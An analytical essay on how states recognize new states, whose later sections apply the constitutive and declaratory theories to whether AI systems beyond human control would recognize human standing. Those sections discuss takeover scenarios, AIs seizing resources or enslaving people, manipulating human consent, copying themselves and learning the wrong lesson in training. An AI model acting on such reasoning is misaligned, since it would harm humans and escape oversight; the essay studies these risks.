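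Coggins (2017) reports in *How Do States Respond to Secession* that about two-thirds of the movements that demanded independence between 1931 and 2002 achieved it. Some defeated their governments on the battlefield, but more won through a mixture of violence at home, short of full-scale war, and persuasion abroad. Other states did not usually require full control before recognizing a new state, so Bosnia was less exceptional than it looks.

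A movement did better if the territory it claimed was an existing unit, such as a province, and worse if that territory crossed several countries' borders. Colonial boundaries once helped too, but Coggins doubts they will again, because formal colonialism is unlikely to return. The two-thirds rate covers the decades of decolonization, so it probably overstates the chances of a movement starting today.

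Coggins finds that international politics usually matters more than these features and better explains when recognition comes. Governments tend to favor a new state that would weaken their enemies or strengthen their friends. They tend to hold back if they face separatists at home or fear that other powers will ostracize them. She considers coordination among the strongest states the critical factor. Their position decides the outcome when they agree, and events on the ground decide it only when they disagree. Her 2017 essay ranks these influences but does not quantify them.

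This supports the constitutive theory less than it seems to, because Coggins is explaining a different outcome from the one lawyers dispute. She describes the goal of every secessionist movement as membership of the international community, which requires recognition by an overwhelming majority of states. If success means membership, a movement without that recognition has failed by definition, however well it governs. Somaliland would count as a failure even if it has been a state in law since 1991.

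The study is more informative about why governments recognize new states. If they do so mainly to weaken a rival, their decisions are weak evidence about statehood, as are decisions to stop recognizing Taiwan in the hope of investment.

A yes-or-no measure of recognition also misses differences in how governments deal with aspiring states. In *Continuous recognition*, Huddleston (2020) argues that recognition is perhaps the most demanding step a government can take toward an aspiring state, and that many less demanding dealings also build up its sovereignty. He therefore measures international sovereignty on a continuous scale. Because sovereignty can't be observed directly, he infers it from several things that can, much as an examiner infers ability from answers. Taiwan and Somaliland look alike if we ask only whether most states recognize them, but Taiwan's trade agreements and unofficial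 embassies should put it well ahead on a scale like Huddleston's.

Kosovo is an exception to the usual agreement among the great powers. Siroky, Popovic and Mirilovic (2021) note in *Unilateral secession, international recognition, and great power contestation* that earlier research expected these powers to converge quickly, but they had not done so over Kosovo after more than ten years. The researchers used a Cox model, which estimates how various factors change the chance that a country that has not yet recognized Kosovo will do so at a given time. They found evidence that military ties to the United States influenced which countries granted recognition.

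This comparison has an advantage over studies of many movements because all the governments were judging the same territory. Kosovo's population and degree of control cannot explain why Albania recognized it in 2008 and Spain did not. Allies of the United States may also share its opinions, so their military ties to it may not be the whole cause.

### Sterio's unwritten criterion

In *On the Right to External Self-Determination* (2010), the law professor Milena Sterio reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the cases she counts as successes (East Timor and Kosovo) and failures (Chechnya, South Ossetia and Abkhazia). She argues that a people seeking independence must show that it has suffered oppression, that its central government is relatively weak, that an international body has administered the territory, and that the most powerful states support it.

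Sterio thinks great-power support matters most because it affects everything else on the list. Powerful states can arm a parent government or leave it weak, and they can draw attention to a people's suffering or play it down. Five of them can also veto a Security Council decision to send international administrators.

East Timor became independent in 2002 after its outside support changed, though its people's claim had stayed much the same. During the Cold War the United States, Britain and Australia helped Indonesia keep control of the territory. Indonesia's longtime ruler, Suharto, fell in 1998, and his successor allowed a vote on independence the next year. Great-power support, a weakened parent state and that state's consent all came within a few years, so it is hard to say which of them was necessary.

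South Ossetia and Abkhazia are difficult cases for the rule, because Russia, a great power, recognizes both. Sterio explains that the Western powers oppose them because Georgia is an ally against Russia. But applying the rule then requires knowing how many great powers are enough, or which ones, and the collective version of the constitutive theory has the same difficulty. Macedonia is also a problem, since Greece, which is not a great power, delayed its recognition by the rest of the EC.

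Great-power support may be a criterion in practice without being one in law. Sterio herself says that a decision by the great powers "should not have any bearing on the legality" of a separation, and she regrets that it determines the outcome. A declaratory theorist can accept nearly everything she reports about politics. But if the law required great-power support, the declaratory theory would largely fail, because an entity could meet the criteria only if existing states accepted it. In a later book, Sterio proposes legal guidelines for judging secessions so that they are no longer decided by politics by default.

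### Fabry's history of the norms

Interests alone do not easily explain why the standard for recognition has changed. Fabry (2010), in *Recognizing States*, traces the practice since 1776 and finds a turning point around 1950. From 1815 until then, governments mostly treated recognition as acknowledging that a people had established a state in fact, and so had shown that it wanted independence. Since the 1950s, they have treated recognition as acknowledging an entitlement to independence under international law.

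Fabry's account explains some results that otherwise look inconsistent. In 1918, Finland did not count as a state until it had restored order. The Congo did not have to meet this condition in 1960, because by then colonies were entitled to independence. Rhodesia's settlers had the control that the older standard required, but the newer standard did not entitle them to independence.

Rhodesia is also good evidence that norms restrain governments. Even its suppliers, Portugal and South Africa, never recognized it. They may have feared the reaction of other states, which would fit Coggins's point about ostracism. But other states would hardly have ostracized them unless they cared about the rule against recognizing Rhodesia, so the norm must still be part of the explanation.

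Coggins concedes that norms matter when the leaders of powerful countries think they should. She also admits that it is hard to separate the influence of norms from that of strategic interest. If the United States supports a movement seceding from an authoritarian rival, it may be acting on democratic principle or trying to weaken the rival.

The governments that recognized Kosovo denied that they were setting a precedent, and so did Russia when it recognized the two Georgian regions. They would have had little reason to deny it if nobody expected them to follow general rules. Griffiths (2017), who compares existing states to a club and secessionist movements to applicants, argues that strong states often do what they want but that evolving norms guide their decisions.

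Peoples who are not entitled to independence under the newer standard still seek it, and Fabry doubts that governments will find a lasting basis for recognition other than statehood in fact. Returning to that basis would help Somaliland's claim and weaken Palestine's, which is one reason to expect strong resistance.

### Did the great powers make winners or pick them?

Green's *Successful Secession and the Value of International Recognition* starts from the strong positive correlation between recognition and successful secession. Recognition may help a movement win by bringing it money, weapons and diplomatic support. But governments may also withhold recognition until a movement is clearly winning, as John Quincy Adams said the United States had done with Spain's colonies. Recognition would then correlate with success even if it did nothing to cause it.

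Coggins found that other states did not usually require full control before granting recognition, which is some evidence against this second explanation. It is not conclusive, because a government can often tell who will win before the fighting ends.

The parent state's consent is a bigger complication. In most of the successes Coggins counts, the parent state eventually permitted independence, and other governments rarely withhold recognition after that. If an exhausted colonial power gives up a colony and everyone then recognizes it, the data will show both great-power agreement and a successful movement, although the parent's decision may have caused both. Dropping such cases from the sample would not solve the problem, because foreign pressure may have produced the consent.

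The sample may also leave out movements that expected no support or feared an attack, and so never openly demanded independence. Taiwan's government has avoided a formal declaration because it fears an attack. If there are many such movements, independence is harder to achieve than the two-thirds rate suggests.

Cases in which recognition and control did not go together are a better test. Bosnia was recognized before its government controlled its territory, and foreign governments later helped to preserve it as a single state. Many states have recognized Palestine, but it has not gained more control so far. Taiwan and Somaliland have kept control for decades with hardly any recognition. Recognition seems to change the facts mainly when the recognizing governments are prepared to follow it with troops, money or sanctions. If so, some of the effect that political scientists attribute to recognition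 is due to the help that comes with it.

### Four questions behind the two theories

The theories disagree on four questions: who sets the criteria for statehood, who applies them, whether meeting them creates obligations for others, and whether statehood can later be withdrawn. A declaratory theorist usually says that general international law sets the criteria, that any state or court can apply them, that other states must respect an entity that meets them, and that no recognizing state can take its statehood away. A strict constitutive theorist leaves all of this to the recognizing states. In practice, the answers often come from both theories.

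Powerful states often set the criteria, but states that had recently been applicants themselves also helped to change them for later applicants. European governments judged Japan by an unwritten standard, and EC ministers wrote the 1991 guidelines for particular applicants. But Latin American republics had a large part in the Montevideo Convention, and in 1960 the General Assembly, which by then included many former colonies, proclaimed the right to self-determination that later counted against Rhodesia.

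An applicant for statehood also depends on who applies the criteria, whoever wrote them. Each government decided for itself whether to recognize Kosovo, while the Security Council judged Rhodesia on behalf of all UN members. The Badinter Commission came closest to being an impartial judge in these cases, but it could only advise. EC governments recognized Croatia despite the commission's reservations and refused to recognize Macedonia, which the commission had approved.

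Macedonia also shows that states need not recognize a candidate that meets every published condition, contrary to Lauterpacht's view that they have a duty to do so. There is better evidence of an obligation to *respect* an effective government, since many governments that do not recognize Taiwan still oppose the use of force against it. Japan was in a stronger position than Macedonia or Taiwan because it could rely on Britain's treaty promise to close the British courts in Japan, rather than on a general rule. In Rhodesia's case, other states were obliged to refuse recognition.

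Governments can withdraw recognition more easily than they can end a state. *The Diplomacy of State Derecognition* compares Taiwan, Kosovo and Western Sahara and finds that withdrawals rarely follow a change in whether the territory meets the legal criteria for statehood. Economic leverage, domestic politics and geopolitical influence explain withdrawals better, and the former parent state often campaigns for them.

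The article's conclusion that sovereignty itself is contingent and reversible is too strong as a claim about statehood, because Kosovo's government lost no control over its territory when Palau withdrew recognition. The number of governments that would have to agree to a withdrawal also matters. Honduras could end its relations with Taiwan by itself, but expelling Tuvalu from the UN would take a recommendation from the Security Council and a vote of the General Assembly. The Soviet Union held Latvia for half a century, but the United States never accepted that Latvia had ceased to exist.

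## Human standing among AI systems: earned by criteria or conferred by the powerful

For half a century Latvia's legal existence depended on what stronger countries were willing to accept. Humans as a whole have never been in that position, because they write all the laws. That could change if they build AI systems more capable than themselves. Suppose many such systems are beyond human control and decide among themselves who owns what and whose claims count. Human standing would then mean that those systems treat humans as having rights the systems must respect. Humans might have this standing because they meet certain criteria, or only because the AI systems choose to grant it.

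The law of recognition does not govern AI systems, so the two theories of statehood apply to this scenario only by analogy. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), the law professor Simon Chesterman mostly discusses whether law should treat AI systems as persons, but he observes that the question may eventually become "whether they will recognize us".

There may also not be many AI systems. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that one AI might gain an early lead and dominate its competitors. Several AIs could also merge, or build a joint successor to pursue a combination of their goals. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the outcome hard to predict and do not claim that a single AI will necessarily emerge. If one did, humans would have nobody else to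 appeal to, and the comparison with a community of states would be much less useful.

### When humans are the recognizers

For now, humans decide the legal standing of AI systems. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter classes AI systems as objects, which have no rights or duties. The paper expects this classification to cause trouble as the systems become more humanlike, for example when people want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance.

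They distinguish two ways of being a person in law. A corporation is a person because a legal act made it one, and another legal act can end it. A human being is a person independently of any such act, and her rights rest on facts about her nature, such as her dignity. In their terms, law *constitutes* corporations but *recognizes* human beings. On their account, a legislature that gives a river legal personality creates an organization of people with rights and duties concerning the river, and it can later abolish that organization but not the river itself.

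This distinction closely resembles the one between the constitutive and declaratory theories. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, add that a state may withdraw someone's legal identity, meaning its official recognition of her as a natural person, but that this "cannot unmake their personhood". She does lose access to her rights, because states guarantee and enforce them. A declaratory theorist would similarly say that withholding recognition from Somaliland can limit its access to rights but cannot stop it from being a state.

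The distinction would affect a government's power to end an AI. A government can dissolve a corporation at its discretion, so it could also end an AI that was a person only in the corporate sense. Alexander and Simon think that an AI that qualified as a natural person would plausibly have a right to continue existing. They argue that a government could still switch off a dangerous AI with this right if it stored the system so that someone could restart it later. Writers usually cite sentience and the capacity for self-governance as the criteria for natural personhood, and Alexander and Simon judge that today's language models do not meet the leading ones.

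Chesterman divides the reasons for granting personhood into instrumental and inherent ones. Instrumental reasons concern convenience, as when the law lets a corporation own property and answer for its debts, while inherent reasons concern moral worth. This distinction differs slightly from the one Alexander and colleagues draw, because a legislature could grant personhood for inherent reasons and still believe that its own act created the status. Chesterman seems to lean toward that belief. He says that recognition of corporations is "in the gift of the state", and he calls the extension of full personhood to women and indigenous peoples a political achievement rather than a discovery. Alexander and Simon would presumably say that these people were always persons and that the law was wrong about them.

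If AI systems came to decide whom to recognize as persons, humans would want to take Alexander and Simon's side of this argument. Humans could then say that they were persons before any AI recognized them, and that an AI that refused to recognize them was mistaken.

### Criteria of capacity and criteria of nature

That claim needs criteria, and much would depend on which ones the AI systems used. Criteria of capacity concern what a candidate can do. Most of the Montevideo criteria are of this kind, since they require a community to govern a territory and be able to deal with others. There are also criteria of nature, which concern what a candidate is, for example whether it can feel pain.

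Humans would easily pass a test of capacity today, but in the scenario they have lost much of that capacity. They might lose it without any conflict, by handing power grids, courts and armies to systems that run them better. Humanity would then fail Green's test of political independence.

Human judges have already relied on one criterion of capacity, the ability to bear duties. The Nonhuman Rights Project asked New York courts to free two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko. According to Chesterman, the courts accepted that chimpanzees are intelligent but refused to treat them as persons, on the ground that rights presuppose duties in return. Lorimer had made a similar demand of states in 1883. Critics of the rulings pointed out that infants and comatose people are persons even though they have no duties either.

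Even adult humans, who can bear duties, might be denied standing, because AI systems might expect more from a partner than humans do. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect one another's minds to check that a promise is sincere, or redesign themselves so that others can easily see they are trustworthy. Humans can do neither. If AI systems came to think that only a party whose mind can be inspected can make an agreement, humans would not qualify. Non-European countries failed the standard of civilization in much the same way, because it described the habits of the governments applying it.

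People who can no longer govern or bargain would still meet a criterion based on their nature, such as the capacity to feel pain. But someone has to apply the criterion, and the evidence is hard to judge. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for moral status or whether the ability to feel pleasure and pain is also necessary. Scientists also have rival theories of consciousness. Some tie it to the way information flows through a mind, others to living brains or bodies. An AI system could adopt, without obvious bad faith, a theory under which humans do not count.

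Chesterman warns against treating a machine's eloquence as evidence of experience. An AI that doubted human consciousness could raise the same objection to human testimony. Humans could give the good answer that they did not learn to talk about pain by imitating another species, but they would have to convince the AI systems of it.

Agreement on the facts might not be enough either. Salib and Goldstein observe that factory farming is legal and common even though many animals can suffer. Many people who eat pork would agree that pigs feel pain, but meeting that criterion gains pigs little protection. Whether meeting the criteria creates obligations is one of the four questions on which the theories of statehood differ, and how humans treat animals suggests that it is the hardest to settle in favor of the weak.

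Designers could try to build respect for human beings into AI systems from the start, but a system may learn something that merely coincided with the intended lesson during training. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect apples in a simple game world full of monsters. The AI also learned to collect shields, which protected it from the monsters, and it kept collecting shields in a world without monsters. Similarly, a system that people train while they can still switch it off might learn to respect whoever can switch it off, which is a criterion of capacity. People might not notice that the system had learned the wrong criterion until they could no longer switch it off.

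### Property rights for AI systems only

AI systems might need property rights and a rule of law for their own dealings, but Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that these rules would also protect humans. Two AIs can agree to leave each other's belongings alone without agreeing that humans own anything. They argue that an AI that took things from humans would probably not get a reputation as a thief, any more than a farmer does when he takes eggs from a hen. They add that humans did not respect the property rights of dodos or, until fairly recently, those of people from other cultures.

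The history of recognition gives this argument some support. European governments made and kept agreements with one another while they were seizing land from peoples whom Lorimer put in his outermost zone. Other Europeans did not generally conclude from these seizures that the governments' promises were worthless.

The comparison with the hen is less convincing, because hens have never had an agreement with a farmer. Humans may well have contracts with AI systems, and an AI that broke them would be breaking the same kind of promise it makes to other AIs. A string of broken contracts might alarm the other AIs if they judge trustworthiness by past conduct, but if they can inspect its mind, they may be able to see that it cheats only humans. The argument therefore depends more on mind inspection than the hen comparison makes it seem, and nobody yet knows how well that would work between superhuman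 systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that human property would be unstable. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it. They predict that humans would end up with almost all the power there, though nobody could say in advance when or how. Humans who owned most of the Earth among far more capable AI systems would be in the mice's position.

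This is a good reason not to rely on existing titles to property. It applies less to modest claims, because the mice start with nearly everything, and respecting their rights would mean leaving nearly everything to them. A claim to enough land and energy to live on might last longer than a claim to most of the planet. Liechtenstein has kept its small territory among much stronger neighbors, although those neighbors are states like itself.

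### When trade pays better than conflict

Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful. They want humans to give capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs, because they think this would make conflict less attractive to both sides. Humans confer the rights in this proposal, but the argument is about when two parties with different goals gain more from trade than from fighting, so we can also ask what it implies for AI systems deciding how to treat humans.

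They begin without any rights. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against another attacker. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters at this stage.

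The next scenario gives an AI basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted by humans, but humans can still make it work for them. An obedient AI gets 1,500 and the humans who exploit it get 3,500. Fighting back would bring the AI only 1,000, so it obeys, and there is a kind of peace.

The peace is fragile. If a surprise attack on a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no set of basic protections would keep the peace. To make obedience worthwhile, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 of the 3,999, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that the party granting such protections would honor them for long, because whatever one side gains from them, the other loses.

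That objection should worry humans if the roles are reversed. A right not to be killed or driven from the land is a basic protection of this kind. If humans had nothing to sell, honoring that right would burden AI systems and bring them nothing in return.

Contracts are different because both parties gain from them. In the example, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, and trade continues until somebody attacks. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than a surprise attack would bring. Peace is then the best outcome for both. Mutual attack is still possible, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help each side expect cooperation instead.

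In a footnote, they say that if later gains count for less than earlier ones, more trades will generally be needed to outweigh a surprise attack. Sometimes no number is enough. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less today than the one before it, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than the value of a surprise attack. With these payoffs, trade is better only if each trade keeps more than 99.94 percent of the value of the previous one. Trades made every second could easily meet that condition, but yearly trades probably could not.

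#### Would humans have anything to sell?

All of this requires humans to remain useful. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AI systems became better at every task. Their example is Alice, a tax lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 of billable time, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it more slowly. An AI whose computing time was extremely valuable might hire humans to maintain its servers for the same reason.

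This works only if humans do not use up whatever the AI is short of. An AI short of computer chips could gain by employing people, who do not need chips to live. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark".

They also restrict their argument to moderately powerful AI systems, for which a war with humans would be risky, and set aside those that could reliably overpower humanity. The scenario here may involve the stronger kind. Their argument also depends on courts to enforce contracts. They concede that an agreement not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because there might be no court left after a breach, but ordinary courts can enforce a sale. In this scenario, AI systems would run the courts, and humans would need some standing in them before they could rely on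 a contract. Trade therefore cannot fully explain how humans would get that standing.

### Restraint without rights

The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers an AI that humans cannot punish. The AI gives no weight to human welfare but wants something humans produce, such as zinc. Thompson finds three reasons why it might not take everything.

Competition is one reason an AI might hold back from taking everything people produce. If several equally strong AIs each control an area, people who lose everything to one can move their production to another's area. Suppose, using invented figures, that the local AI can either take 100 this year and 20 in every later year, because people leave, or take 60 every year and keep them there. By holding back, it gives up 40 now and gains an extra 40 in each later year. It will hold back if it values next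 year's gains at least half as much as this year's.

People might be unable to leave because the AIs collude or one AI has no rivals. The same calculation can still restrain a monopolist, since people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing. Thompson expects such an AI to behave like a "rational autocrat" that taxes its subjects, and to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

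Thompson's last case is an AI with only one chance to take anything. Humans can protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing, and offering to produce more if the AI pays in advance. The AI will pay if it is patient enough and values the goods more than leaving humans alone. By Thompson's own payoffs, people whom a patient AI pays in advance do better than those under the autocrat, who never pays them. This contradicts his claim that human welfare gets worse with each case.

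The autocrat and the competing AIs never trade because taking is easier for them. Their subjects are better off than they would be under unlimited plunder, but they have no rights. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning covers an AI that enslaves people and keeps them healthy because they produce more. Such treatment gives people some protection without giving them human standing.

The restraint disappears if the AI can replace human production. Suppose that after taking everything it could use the land itself and earn 70 a year instead of 20. Taking everything would then bring 100 followed by 70 every year, compared with 60 every year from taxing humans, so it would be the better choice however patient the AI was. Thompson briefly considers an AI that wants nothing humans make but harms them as a side effect. He suggests they might compensate it for stopping, but they could do that only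 if they had something it would accept.

| Argument | Why AI systems would or would not hold back | What it assumes about humans |
|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | They can respect one another's claims and ignore those of humans | They are neither useful nor dangerous enough to matter |
| Salib and Goldstein | Repeated trade is worth more than a risky attack | They have labor or resources worth buying, and can fight back |
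| Thompson, competing AIs | People would take their production to a rival | They produce something valuable and can move |
| Thompson, single AI | Taking everything would reduce later output | They produce more than the AI could get by replacing them |
| Thompson, sale on credit | It cannot steal what nobody has made | They can withhold work that it wants |

These writers disagree mainly about how long humans will remain useful or hard to defeat. None of their economic arguments gives a reason to protect humans who are neither. Protection for those humans would have to come from the AI systems' values or from rules that the systems followed even when it was not in their interest.

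### What rules of recognition would require of AI systems

#### A duty to recognize

For AI systems to have a duty of recognition like Lauterpacht's, they would need shared criteria, a way of deciding whether humans met them, and a willingness to act against any AI that refused to recognize humans who did. AI systems might be better at the last two than states have been. If they could inspect one another's minds, as no foreign ministry can, they could discover that one of them was secretly planning to break the duty. But they would first have to want such a duty, and being able to enforce it gives them no reason to want it.

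Existing human rights law does not fill this gap. Alexander and Simon derive a right to protection from AI harms from the rights to life and security and the prohibition of genocide. States have the duty to provide that protection, but they could do little to fulfil it once they could no longer restrain the systems. Chesterman describes proposals to turn constitutional and human rights norms into constraints that machines can follow, in the hope of creating "law-abiding minds". The duty would then be part of the systems' own goals, and its reliability would depend on how well training had instilled it.

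Even AI systems that accepted the duty might restrict people severely. Human rights law lets governments quarantine people or detain them before trial, and Alexander and Simon use those rules to justify switching off a dangerous AI that has rights. AI systems that regarded humans as persons could apply similar rules to humans they considered dangerous.

#### A presumption of continuity

A presumption of continuity, like the one that may preserve Tuvalu's statehood, would also help humans. Humans have legal standing now, while they still meet criteria based on what they can do as well as criteria based on what they are. If AI systems presumed that this standing continued, humans would not have to qualify for it again after losing control, and an AI that denied it would have to show why.

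Such a presumption would require AI systems and their successors to accept the existing human legal order as their starting point. Developers regularly replace AI systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs might merge or build new ones together. Unless a new system inherited the obligations of the systems it replaced, it could claim that it had never agreed to anything, as a new state could under Oppenheim's theory.

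The International Law Commission's rule that a people cannot lose its state without its consent would be difficult to apply to humans' standing among AI systems. The Soviet Union could cite sham elections in the Baltic states in 1940 as evidence of consent. Chesterman mentions that a superintelligence might manipulate people into compliance. It could perhaps obtain a vote that looked much freer than those of 1940, so AI systems would also have to accept limits on how they obtained human consent.

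Chesterman observes that the set of legal persons has rarely shrunk. This is only mildly reassuring, since humans have always decided who belongs to it, and he himself asks whether they will continue to do so. The Baltic precedent is mixed as well, since Latvians recovered control of their country only when Soviet power collapsed. Respecting continuity for humans would also mean forgoing much more than respecting it for Tuvalu, if it covered all the land and energy that humans own today.

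#### Several recognizers

If several AI systems could recognize human standing, people could leave one for another, as in Thompson's case of competing AIs. This requires that the systems remain independent, do not collude, and cannot or will not stop people from leaving. The boundaries between them must also be fairly secure. Thompson notes that when many AIs have only a weak hold on what humans own, each may get just one chance to take it. Human safety would then depend partly on whether AI systems recognized one another's territory.

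AI systems could also disagree about whether humans have standing, as states disagree about whether Kosovo is a state. If one AI rejected human standing, the others could help the people living under its control only by confronting that AI.

If human standing depended on how many AI systems accepted it, the rule would be even harder to apply than a similar rule for states. Salib and Goldstein point out that millions of copies with the same goals, acting together, may amount to a single decision-maker. Anyone counting recognitions would have to decide whether to count those copies as one or as millions, and an AI that expected to lose the count could make more copies.

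### Where the comparison with states fails

States that decide whether to recognize a new state are judging a candidate of their own kind. Many of the governments that supported self-determination in 1960 represented former colonies, which knew what it was like to depend on others' approval. An AI system judging humans will never have been a human community seeking recognition. It might still favor a rule that the strong must respect the weak, because it fears more powerful successors. That is a real reason for hope, but a rule that protected older AI systems and left humans out would serve the AI equally well.

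States also need recognition from one another. Portugal and South Africa had reason to fear ostracism if they recognized Rhodesia, and Britain gave up its courts in Japan in return for access to the country's interior. AI systems much stronger than humans might not need anything that human recognition could give them.

Humans have something to offer AI systems at present because only humans can give them legal rights. Humans could recognize some AI systems now in exchange for being recognized by them later, but the AI systems would receive their side of the bargain long before humans needed theirs. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems rights to self-improvement and unsupervised copying because these could quickly change the balance of power on which cooperation depends. Alexander and Simon give a separate reason for considering recognition: a gap between the status an AI has and the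 status it thinks it should have could lead to conflict.

Weak candidates for statehood can often find a patron. Taiwan buys American weapons, NATO-led troops are stationed in Kosovo, and Tuvalu has a treaty with Australia. If humanity as a whole needed a patron to support its standing among AI systems, it could turn only to another AI system.

Finally, people keep some rights even when their state has none. Other governments had to accept Namibian marriages, for example, even though South Africa's rule there was illegal. If AI systems did not recognize humans as holders of rights at all, humans would lack a more basic legal status to fall back on. AI systems might still protect them the way people protect animals or rivers. New Zealand, for example, protects the Whanganui River through human guardians. But as Yudkowsky and Soares note, human law protects ecosystems and pets according to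 human values and tastes, and AI systems might not value or like humans.
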